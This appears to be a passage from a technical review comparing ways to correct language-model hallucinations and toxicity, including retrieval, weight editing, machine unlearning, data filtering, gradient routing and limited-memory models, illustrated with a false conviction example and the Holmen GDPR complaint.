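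They also tried the method on a model they had fine-tuned to answer questions about crimes such as robbery. The share of harmful answers fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, compared with 45.8% for gradient ascent. The method would not help the customer-service firm much, because its model's insults aren't tied to any topic the search could match.

Deleting documents is less reliable than adding an instruction. In *Deletion Isn't Enough*, Tavakoli and Sanderson (2026) point out that a model can repeat a fact from its weights after the system has deleted every document containing it. They propose asking the same questions before and after a deletion, and checking the retrieved documents separately from the answers. In their trial, the answers could still reveal deleted facts when the search no longer returned the documents. Removing the mistaken story about Maran from the store would therefore not be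 enough without adding the court report. A blanket instruction to say nothing about her would stop the accusation, but it would also block true answers about her work.

### Cost and reversibility

Estimates of how long a fix takes vary with what counts as one fix. In tests by He and colleagues, an edit to Llama 2 7B took between 0.3 seconds with MEND, which needs separate training first, and 21 seconds with WISE. Luo and colleagues needed about six hours to edit in 1,000 examples but only about 12 minutes to unlearn with the same number, or less than a second per example. In Wang and colleagues' test, gradient ascent took about 16 minutes per topic. Unlearning can therefore be faster than editing when one training run covers many examples, but much slower when a developer runs it for a few topics.

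An entry in a retrieval store is the easiest fix to undo, because the developer can delete it. ROME adds a matrix to the existing weights, so a developer who saved that matrix can subtract it, although any later edits will have been calculated with it in place. Unlearning usually changes weights throughout the model, and the safest way to undo it is to restore a saved copy.

The table combines these comparisons with the evidence on each method alone. None of the studies above used DPR itself, but SCR's retriever has the same dual-encoder design.

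| Method | What changes | Access needed | Cost per fix and per query | Reversibility | Generalisation | Side effects | Use against hallucination | Use against toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, with DPR as its retriever | Text in the store | The store and the prompt | Seconds per fix; up to double the time per query | Easy: delete the entry | Good on rewordings; poor when a question leaves out the name or needs two stored facts | Few on unrelated questions; bad passages can mislead the model | Strong if the store has a reliable source | Weak with factual documents, which can make answers less safe; Goodtriever's stores of example comments do reduce it |
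| Model editing | A few weight matrices, or a side memory | Usually the weights | About 0.3 to 21 seconds per fact; little or nothing per query | Possible with a saved change or copy | Uneven on rewordings; poor on facts that follow | Errors in related facts; many methods collapse after repeated edits | Useful for a few known errors with known answers | DINM makes refusals more common and ProFS reduces abuse, with some loss of fluency |
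| Machine unlearning | Weights, often throughout the model | The weights, a forget set and usually a retain set | Under a second per example to 16 minutes per topic; nothing per query | Needs a saved copy | Often limited to the form of question used in training | Needless refusals, lost knowledge and new false answers | Can suppress a known falsehood, but rarely supplies the right answer | Can reduce it without a replacement for each reply; gains vary widely |

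## In what sense the methods are reactive and external

A more general criticism of retrieval, editing and unlearning is that they correct a model too late and from the wrong place. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each method acts after somebody has noticed a fault.
2. Each acts from outside the process that produced the fault.
3. Fixing one fault does not prevent the next.
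4. Therefore, no series of fixes can make a model reliable.

Each source states only part of this, usually about a single method. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) write that privacy law and copyright disputes create a need to remove information after training, and that some unlearning methods leave the model's weights intact. They present both points neutrally. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can rebuild an unlearned ability from harmless knowledge it has kept. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that no finite set of fixes covers every kind of failure in open-ended use.

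*Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023) states the conclusion most directly when it says that model editing "cannot be trusted as a systematic remedy" for the weaknesses of language models. It doesn't extend this criticism to retrieval, which it describes as having a better-defined objective.

### Before or after the first complaint

Developers often install retrieval before anyone has found a particular error. A legal publisher that builds it into a new research tool expects the model to misstate the law sometimes, but doesn't need to know which cases it will get wrong. By contrast, the developer adds the court report about Ilse Maran only after somebody has spotted the false conviction. Installing RAG can therefore be a precaution, even though many of the corrections made with it are reactive.

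Editing fits the description better, since ROME can't run until the developer supplies a subject, a relation and a new answer. But a developer could go through last month's election results and edit in each new office-holder before any user asks. The WikiBigEdit benchmark similarly draws its questions from changes to Wikidata rather than from reported errors.

The customer-service firm that builds a forget set from its logs acts after customers have received the insults. But a developer who uses RMU to suppress knowledge of biological weapons before releasing a model is trying to prevent a harm that has not happened. Spracklen and colleagues also used a program to search for invented package names, so finding one did not depend on a programmer installing it.

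### Outside the weights and outside training

"External" can describe where a correction is stored or how a developer makes it. RAG is usually external in both senses, because the text is stored outside the weights and the model's original training doesn't change. ATLAS is an exception in the second sense, because its language model was pretrained together with its retriever.

ROME and NPO change the weights but not the training data or the original training procedure, so the false conviction may return if the developer trains a successor on the same newspaper story. Retrieval, the most external fix, is the easiest to carry over to another model, because the developer could add the court report directly to the new model's document store. The matrix that ROME added to the old model would not work in the new one, whose keys and values are different.

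Some unlearning methods also leave the model's weights unchanged. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* describes in-context unlearning, which puts the examples to forget in the prompt with altered labels or answers, alongside correct examples of what to keep. In another method, Unlearning from Logit Difference, the developer trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and suppress the retain set, the reverse of what the finished system should do. As the main model generates text, the program subtracts the assistant's score for each possible next token from the main model's score.

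Suppose the main model gives "convicted" a score of 5 and "witness" a score of 3, while the assistant gives them 4 and 1. Subtracting the assistant's scores leaves 1 for "convicted" and 2 for "witness". If these were the only two options, the probability of "convicted" would fall from 88% to 27%. Removing the assistant would restore the original answer. Lizzo and Heck count this reversibility as an advantage, but note that the method needs more memory and more computation for each answer.

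Intervening during training would not guarantee a correct answer, because the theorem of Kalai and colleagues applies even when the training data contains no errors. Applying a fix outside the training process is therefore not a weakness in itself.

### One edit and a maintained store

"One-time" describes a single edit well. ROME calculates the new value once, and the change then stays fixed. If a developer edits in the name of a company's chief executive and the executive later resigns, the edited fact becomes wrong.

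A document store can change every day, and a system such as ERASE revises old entries as new documents arrive. But a store that nobody maintains is as fixed as an edit. Editing can also be ongoing, since AlphaEdit and UltraEdit are meant for long sequences of corrections. The objection then becomes that the work never ends, which also applies to keeping an encyclopedia up to date.

### Whether fixes add up to reliability

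Barez and colleagues suggest that fixing one fault may not prevent the next. For example, removing a model's knowledge of one chemical synthesis might lead it to suggest making harmful substances from other materials by another route. They also argue that a model's values emerge from its broader knowledge and abilities, so removing selected knowledge can't reliably change them. Adding more fixes may make matters worse, because the performance losses from several safety techniques can compound.

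The argument from Arbuzov and colleagues is more abstract. If a domain keeps producing kinds of failure that need a new fix, any finite list of fixes must leave some of them uncovered. This is close to true by definition. Their estimate of how hard the remaining kinds are to find is more informative. They assume that the number of kinds discovered grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed, which gives

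T ≥ exp((q − A) / σ)

where T is the number of failures a developer has to observe to find q kinds, and A and σ are constants for the domain. They use a σ of 1.85, a cautious value based on published collections of model errors. Finding five more kinds then multiplies the minimum number of observed failures by about 15, and finding ten more multiplies it by about 220.

Arbuzov and colleagues are much more optimistic about narrow uses, such as customer support with a fixed set of tasks, documents and rules. (They call such a setting a "patch", which is unrelated to the meaning of the word here.) In these settings, the same failures tend to recur. They cite a study of 14 models in which two types of error accounted for 86.35% of the failures on HumanEval, a programming test. As a rough guide, they estimate that fixing the m most common of C kinds of failure covers a share of the failures equal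 to

ln m / ln C

With 17 kinds of failure, five fixes would cover about 57% of failures and ten would cover about 81%, if each fix completely removed one kind. These figures are only for planning. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a narrow use has a limited number of kinds of failure, and nobody has yet measured how quickly new kinds appear within one deployment. A change in the firm's customers or policies could also introduce new kinds.

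A single kind of failure, such as false claims about private individuals, can include a vast number of possible false statements. Using ROME on Maran's role at the trial would correct one of them. Requiring the system to find a source before it says anything about a named person could prevent many others. The claim that one fix doesn't prevent the next fault therefore applies strongly to edits of single facts, but less strongly to fixes aimed at a whole class of errors. DINM, for example, made models more likely to refuse harmful requests that were not in its single training example.

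Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "reliable" means. No list of fixes will rule out every error in every use, but neither would training on perfect data. A series of fixes may still reduce errors enough for one well-defined job. Pinter and Elhadad call for developers to use editing cautiously and to limit language models to uses in which editing isn't critical. They also worry that editing encourages people to trust models for facts.

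### Corrections that training cannot make

Some corrections have to come after training, so it is fair to criticize a fix as reactive only when better training could have prevented the fault. A model whose training ended in March can't have learned about a court judgment issued in June. A developer also can't know in advance who will ask for their data to be deleted under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because it concerns specific, identifiable data rather than a broad ability. They add that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while tests of unlearning can only give probabilities.

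An external correction is also easier to check than an edit to the weights. Anyone with access to the store can read the court report, check it against the court's own records and delete it if it is wrong. ROME's change to a weight matrix is a large block of numbers that nobody can check by reading.

*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) discusses a design that makes more use of this advantage. A developer would keep material that might attract deletion requests, such as newspaper articles, in a document store instead of the training data, and would satisfy a request by deleting the document. However, quotations and paraphrases of the articles could remain in the training data. In one experiment, this design performed almost as well as a model trained on everything. Liu also points out that some things a model learns, such as the ability to write concisely, aren't documents. Politeness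 is similar, so the design would do little for the customer-service firm.

### Saving corrections for the next retraining

Liu suggests that developers who regularly retrain their base models could also collect deletion requests and satisfy them together in the next training run, and that governments could require such retraining and set deadlines for it. This is reactive, because the requests arrive after the fault, but it isn't external, because the developer changes the data that the next model learns from.

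In Maran's case, the developer could add the court report to a document store immediately. Before the next training run, it would also replace the mistaken newspaper story in the training data with the report. Removing every text that names her would be a mistake, because a model that has never seen a person's name may still invent an answer about them.

OpenAI made a similar promise in a different case, described in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). Someone had asked which personal data OpenAI held and used for training. In November 2024, OpenAI told this person that it would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs. It also said that it has no index for finding everything about an individual. It could search the training data for an identifier such as an email address, and it found no instance of this person's, but such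 a search would not find every mention of them. A search for Maran's full name would likewise miss an article that calls her only "the engineer".

A developer that retrains only once a year could also leave a false accusation in its model for months, so the person accused would still need a temporary fix. After retraining, it could be hard to prove that the developer had removed the data because, as Liu explains, two different datasets can produce the same model. For example, if several points lie exactly on a straight line, removing one doesn't change the line of best fit. An auditor who sees only the final weights may therefore be unable to tell which dataset the developer used.

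### The Holmen complaint

In August 2024, a Norwegian man called Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) quotes the reply, which stated that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen had never been accused of a crime and was not a public figure, but the reply correctly gave his home town and number of sons. noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate.

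Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". OpenAI later added web search to ChatGPT, which then stopped calling him a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). In a response quoted in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an earlier version and that online search had improved accuracy. OpenAI added search after the false answer, but as a general feature and apparently not in response to Holmen.

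Web search, a general feature, suited the problem better than a single edit would have. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had also entered his brother's name that day and got several different stories, all false. Editing the facts about Holmen would probably not have corrected the stories about his brother, whereas web search could help with both men. noyb also accepted that Holmen's earlier searches might have influenced the answer about his children.

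noyb says that the incorrect data may still be part of the model, and that Holmen can't be sure it has gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. In an earlier case about a public figure's date of birth, noyb reports, OpenAI said that it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it. noyb argues that hiding false information isn't enough, because the GDPR also covers data that a company processes internally.

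The model might still produce the story if it answered without searching. But the weights may never have contained a false record about Holmen. According to *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, a legal analysis from October 2026, hallucinations are new content, not copies of errors in the training data. That is too sweeping, because models also repeat falsehoods from their training data, but it is plausible for Holmen, who had no public profile. If the model combined his name and town with patterns from crime reports, retraining it on similar text could produce another false story.

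noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine. The fine-tuning would itself be a reactive fix, made outside the model's original training.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no substantial power over the model. PPC Land reported that in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled an Italian fine against OpenAI because Italy had no authority to judge the company. In late November 2026, noyb still listed Holmen's complaint as pending, with the last update dated 30 June 2025.

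## Controlling learning and forgetting during training

With integrated control, developers shape the model during training instead of fixing it afterwards. They can filter the training text, choose which tokens the model learns from, protect old knowledge while adding new knowledge, and store particular facts in a removable part of the model or in a database.

### Filtering the training data

Most developers already filter their pretraining data, though often crudely. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of text, such as pages from certain web addresses or with explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information.

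None of these filters would reliably catch the newspaper's mistaken story about Ilse Maran, because it is politely written and appeared only once. A filter that deleted her name as personal data would stop the model from learning the false claim that she was convicted, but also from learning that she was a witness.

More precise filtering can prevent a model from learning a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to teach models biology but not medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to mark the medical tokens in a large collection of educational web pages. They then either let the model read these tokens as context without training it to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

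With medical tokens replaced, the largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power, because medical passages also occur in documents about other subjects. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on other subjects.

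Filtering out knowledge does not by itself stop a model from answering. When Rathi and Radford asked ordinary health questions, the models trained with token filtering gave answers that were ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Further training can teach a filtered model to refuse, and the filtered models learned this better than the unfiltered one. Without that training, a filtered model could hallucinate answers where it lacks knowledge.

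### Why some toxic data may help

Filtering abusive text out of training data to prevent toxicity can make a model harder to detoxify later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on the same amount of clean web text, adding between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse.

Their explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity. A model has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of feature i as

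E_i = max |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is its direction, with length 1, and the maximum is over all other features j. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless feature, pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it strongly along that other direction. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it reduced the difference.

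The larger models seemed to follow the same pattern. Simple classifiers could detect toxicity from their attention heads more accurately when the training data included 4chan. Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads away from a toxic direction as the model writes. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. It also shows loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

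| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Strong steering raised the model's perplexity from about 14 to 25, so the score of 2.63 is less impressive than it looks. The result for weak steering is better evidence, because the weakly steered model with 10% of its data from 4chan was both less toxic and better at predicting ordinary text than the strongly steered clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions benefited much less from the toxic data, with scores of 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the model trained on some 4chan data.

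Toxicity after steering began to rise again once 4chan supplied more than 10% of the data. That figure comes from models with one billion weights and an unusually clean starting dataset, so it may not hold for larger ones. Releasing the weights also carries a risk, because a user who removes the steering gets a more toxic model than one trained on clean text.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) offers a way to reconcile these results with those on medical knowledge. It found that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that stayed ignorant even after attempts to train the knowledge back in. It hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Li and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis, since their clean model still scored 41.40.

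If this hypothesis is right, filtering is better suited to Maran's case than to the customer-service model's insults. But the developer would have to know before training began that the newspaper's story was false.

### Learning some tokens and forgetting others

A developer can also keep a document and control what the model learns from each token. Taheri Ghahrizjani, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, apply this to fine-tuning. They first train a reference model on a separate sample of the data. They then score every token in the main training set by how much more predictable that preliminary training made it:

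Q = ℓ(original model) − ℓ(reference model)

where ℓ is again −log of the token's probability. If the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69 and Q is 0.92. If it falls from 0.3 to 0.2, Q is −0.41. The method treats the 70% of tokens with the highest scores as useful and the rest as misleading, and then trains the original model to reduce

L = L_useful − λ · L_misleading

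The first term trains the model on the useful tokens, and the second applies gradient ascent to the others. The weight λ rises steadily from zero to about 0.25, so forgetting becomes stronger as training continues.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning and with ignoring the low-scoring tokens. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The average also covers reading comprehension, logic, multilingual questions and arithmetic.

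| Method | TruthfulQA, 1B | 3B | 8B | Average of five tests, 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 37.83 | 39.45 | 45.08 | 27.63 | 37.40 | 42.67 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.74 | 42.95 | 44.51 | 30.37 | 46.90 | 51.02 |
| Ignoring low-scoring tokens | 42.40 | 47.23 | 52.38 | 32.35 | 48.78 | 55.06 |
| Forgetting them | 44.83 | 50.32 | 58.39 | 34.86 | 52.18 | 59.27 |

Forgetting gave the highest average at every size, and the improvement on TruthfulQA is relevant to hallucination. The journal version, by Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), also reports better performance across several model architectures.

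But the score measures whether training on other examples made a token easier to predict, not whether the token is true, so a falsehood repeated throughout the data could score well. The score also favours general patterns and may penalise one-off facts. No other example would help a model predict that Maran was a witness, so the method might class "witness" as misleading and train the model to avoid it.

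The method is also sensitive to its settings. When Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues treated only 40% of tokens as useful, performance fell sharply because the forgetting term then applied to many good tokens. On the 3B model, the best constant value of λ gave an average of 49.59, compared with 52.18 when λ rose during training.

### Forgetting knowledge that interferes

A model's existing knowledge can interfere with learning a new task. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents Learning With Forgetting, a method that looks for conflicting knowledge and unlearns some of it during fine-tuning.

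Developers often don't have the original pretraining data, so the method has the model write out what it knows. To improve at mathematics, for example, it might first answer questions about science and dentistry. The method then estimates how far training on each answer would move the weights from where the new task needs them. This "forgetting confidence" is

FC(x) = ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − αg_i − θ*_i)²

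Here θ_i is a weight in the original model, g_i is the gradient for answer x, α is the size of the trial step, and θ*_i is the same weight after ordinary training on the new task. F_i is larger for weights that matter more to that task.

Suppose the model has only one weight. It is now 0.5, the new task needs it to be 0.8, and F is 2. An answer that would move the weight to 0.4 scores 0.16, while one that would move it to 0.6 scores 0.04. The higher-scoring answer conflicts more with the task, so the method would unlearn it first. During fine-tuning, the model learns from seven examples of the new task for every answer it unlearns by gradient ascent.

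On Llama 3.2 1B, average accuracy across five tasks rose from 39.12% with ordinary fine-tuning to 40.91% when the method could select what to forget from all the other subjects. The gain was largest in psychology, from 46.42% to 50.10%. Selecting from only one subject was less reliable. A model learning dentistry scored about 4% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning after forgetting psychology, and 4.5% lower after forgetting elementary science.

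These gains are small, and the method isn't designed to remove falsehoods. It can discard a true answer that interferes with the new task. This may suit a specialised model, but a general assistant would need a separate check on what it had lost.

### Preventing new facts from displacing old ones

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts that nobody intended to remove. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studies errors on questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning. It covers only one cause of hallucination, which developers introduce themselves.

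They sorted simple questions about people, places and works into known ones, which the model consistently answered correctly, and unknown ones, which it never did. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

The model learned the question format within one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. There was no such decline when the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew, so the new facts caused the loss, rather than fine-tuning itself.

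If a developer only wants to teach a format or a style, one remedy is to freeze the feed-forward blocks and train only attention:

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

This agrees with evidence from causal tracing that feed-forward blocks are important for recalling facts. But freezing them does not help someone who wants to teach the model that Maran was a witness.

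For that purpose, Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, save a copy as the teacher, and continue training on all the facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ model)

The second term grows as the model's token probabilities move away from the teacher's. The model can still learn a new answer, but the term penalizes other changes in its output. With this term, accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning (a gap of less than 1.5 points).

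The remedy also worked on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on old facts was 7.4 points below the peak after ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below after self-distillation, and 0.9 points below after training only attention. An automated judge rated the self-distilled model's replies slightly better than those of the model with ordinary fine-tuning, and rated the attention-only model's replies somewhat worse.

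Kaplan and colleagues then tested why the loss occurs. They invented places, assigned them to countries and taught the model up to a million of these facts. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts with realistic names lowered accuracy on old facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, accuracy fell by no more than 4 points at any scale, so a simple lack of storage space can't explain the loss.

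Their model of the process treats facts as keys and values, as ROME does. When the model learns a new fact, the change in its score for a possible answer to an old question is

Δs = η · a · (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate, a depends on the two answers, and the dot product measures how similar the subjects' keys are. If the keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.7, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model towards "Greece" for the old place seven times as strongly as it would with a dot product of 0.1. The old answer survives if its lead over the alternatives is large enough.

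A developer who taught the model about Maran would therefore need to check for errors about people with similar names. Self-distillation should reduce these errors, but it preserves what the model has already learned, whether true or false, and doesn't fill gaps left by pretraining. The experiments used models with up to eight billion weights, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some apparently forgotten facts may still be in the weights but harder to recall.

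### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Ordinary training spreads what a model learns across its weights, which is one reason unlearning is difficult. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) instead lets developers choose in advance which part of the model will learn from which data.

The model processes every example in the usual way. But when the training program calculates how to change the weights, it applies a mask that depends on the example's label. The mask might let a biology example change only a small set of units reserved for biology. After training, the developer deletes those units.

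In the first test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added units to the model, directed the learning from selected tokens in these stories to those units, and deleted the units after training. When every story was correctly labelled, the ability was hardest to relearn if the forest stories had been filtered out before training. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, though the model also got worse at other stories.

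Routing can tolerate missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved units have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict unlabelled ones, which leaves less error for the rest of the model to learn from. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the hidden state, and related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became associated with that dimension.

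Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. For an example labelled as biology, their version calculates the changes to all the weights but applies only those to the reserved ones:

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η∇ℓ

θ_rest ← θ_rest

When an example is labelled as something else, the method switches off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples can update all of the model's weights.

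Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. After they deleted these parts, the model needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to catch up with a model that had never lost the knowledge. A model unlearned with RMU needed only 50 steps. A model trained without biology articles needed 325, and one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment needed 350.

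Routing resisted relearning about as well as strict filtering and let the model keep more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Its main drawback was that the model learned general subjects less efficiently, as though trained with 5% less computing power.

The researchers also measured how much unlabelled text leaked into the rest of the model. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, including 144 million Spanish tokens without labels. After they deleted the units reserved for Spanish, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew, but the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

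Later work allows several removable parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) adds a small module to each layer for every labelled category of data. A developer can switch these modules on or off to make one model approximate five models trained on separately filtered data. For example, a hospital might get the modules on infectious diseases, while the public version omits them.

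This method is better suited to removing a broad subject than one false statement. A developer could reserve a module for claims about private individuals and then delete it, which would remove much of what the model had learned about Maran, true and false. But Shilov and colleagues judged removal mainly by how badly the model predicted biology text, and a model can predict text about a subject badly and still answer questions about it. The model would also still need training to say "I don't know".

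### Learning to look facts up

Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs) go further by keeping selected facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) train a model to look these facts up in a database as it generates text.

GPT-4o first marked the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model, trained on these annotations after the worst were discarded, then annotated a Wikipedia collection of about three billion tokens. For example, "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" gains a lookup for Napoleon's birth date, followed by the result and then the rest of the original sentence. The annotations also supply the database's 54.6 million entries.

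Pretraining then uses the loss

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

where m_t is 0 for the value that the database returns and 1 for nearly everything else. The model learns to write the query, but gets no reward for predicting its result. When the date appears again in the sentence, the model can copy it from the lookup, so it has little reason to memorise it.

An LMLM with 382 million weights matched the factual precision of Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many. It also did about as well on tests of language understanding as an ordinary model of the same size. Predicting text was also easier, because looking up a rare fact takes less learning than memorising it.

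With ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, a model can answer from its weights when the store has nothing useful. When an LMLM looks for a missing entry, however, the lookup fails in a way that a program can detect, and the system could respond with "I don't know".

If the annotator had marked Maran's entry, a developer could correct it from "convicted" to "witness" without overcoming the same association in the weights. Without that correction, the newspaper's error would enter the database, because the database comes from the training text, but a developer could at least find it there. The customer-service firm would gain little, since an insulting tone isn't a database entry.

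### Whether deleted facts survive

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested whether deleting a fact from the database makes an LMLM forget it. They made 12,228 deletions across the original database and 12 smaller ones, removing each fact under every alias they had listed. They asked for each fact with the database intact, after the deletion, and after the deletion with lookups turned off.

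With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of cases, which is strong evidence that it rarely answers from its weights. This doesn't prove that the facts are absent from the weights, because the audit checked only answers and the model had learned to depend on lookups. Further training might reveal facts that these questions did not.

With lookups on, more of the deleted facts came back:

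| Database | Deleted answers still given |
|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | 0.7% |
| Small databases with one entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under aliases | 6.2% |
| Similar entries with different answers | 7.2% |
| Paraphrased entries with the same answer | 13.6% |

The search accepts close matches, so it can retrieve a similar entry when the exact one is missing. For example, if a developer deletes the entry for the capital of the United States but leaves one that gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government, the model can still recover the answer from the remaining entry.

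The worst case, 13.6%, is more serious than it looks because the model answered only about 33% of these questions correctly before the deletion, so it kept roughly two-fifths of its accuracy. Deletion worked much better with the original database, where accuracy fell from about 46% to 1%. Even so, this small model often failed to use its database properly, since it reached only 46% with every entry in place.

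Deleting "Ilse Maran, verdict, guilty" could therefore fail if another entry listed her among people convicted at the trial. The developer would have to search for related entries, which is easier in a database than in a matrix of weights.

### Between a patch and integrated control

An LMLM has retrieval built in from the start, so it combines features of patches and integrated control. Pretraining determines where facts will be stored, but correcting a fact afterwards means changing external text in response to an error. Unlike in ordinary retrieval, the developer has prepared the model for such corrections.

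*From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces ResMem, a method that moves knowledge from retrieved passages into a separate network. During training, a language model reads the passages, and ResMem records how they change its predictions. The separate network learns to make the same changes without the passages. When a user asks a question, the system adds this network's scores to those of the original model, whose weights never change.

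ResMem raised Mistral 7B's average score on five question-answering datasets from 32.83 to 34.48 without needing a search at answer time. But a developer can no longer correct one fact by deleting a document, because the added network has already learned from it and can only be removed as a whole.

Self-distillation, like preference training, can be part of integrated control or part of a patch. It belongs to integrated control when a developer uses it in the planned fine-tuning of a new model, but to a patch when the developer uses it to add the court report after a complaint about Maran.

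### Labels, mistakes and later changes

Most of these methods need somebody to identify the relevant data before the model learns from it. Automatic classifiers make this affordable, but they are inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues point out that the classifier used in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it would remove over 8% of the training data. Rathi and Radford found that even poor classifiers could work if they filtered more aggressively, though this removed more useful text.

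False statements are harder to label than passages about biology. A classifier can recognise the subject of a passage from its words, but "Ilse Maran was convicted" has the same words whether or not it is true. Learning With Forgetting and the token scores of Taheri Ghahrizjani and colleagues do not need human labels, but they select for usefulness to training rather than truth.

Mistakes in pretraining are also hard to undo. If a filter wrongly removes a subject, the developer has to train the model on it later or start again. Adding routing to a finished model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge from an already trained model into removable parts. Masking the gradients kept new information out of the original weights but did not remove what was already there. On a test of how much hazardous knowledge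 remained, the model scored 68.4% with masking alone and 64.3% with two further mechanisms designed to move old knowledge out.

Another limitation is the small size of the models tested. Cloud and colleagues' largest language model had 700 million weights, Shilov and colleagues' had 254 million, and Zhao and colleagues' had 382 million. Encouragingly, filtering and routing became more effective as model size increased within the ranges tested. But the leading commercial models are far larger, and pretraining many large models to compare methods would be very expensive.

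Events after training, such as a new court judgment, still require corrections, and some designs make these easier than others. In an LMLM, the developer changes one entry and any related ones. With gradient routing, the developer can delete a whole module but needs another method to add the new judgment. A filtered model has no dedicated place for the correction, so the developer would have to use retrieval, editing or more fine-tuning.
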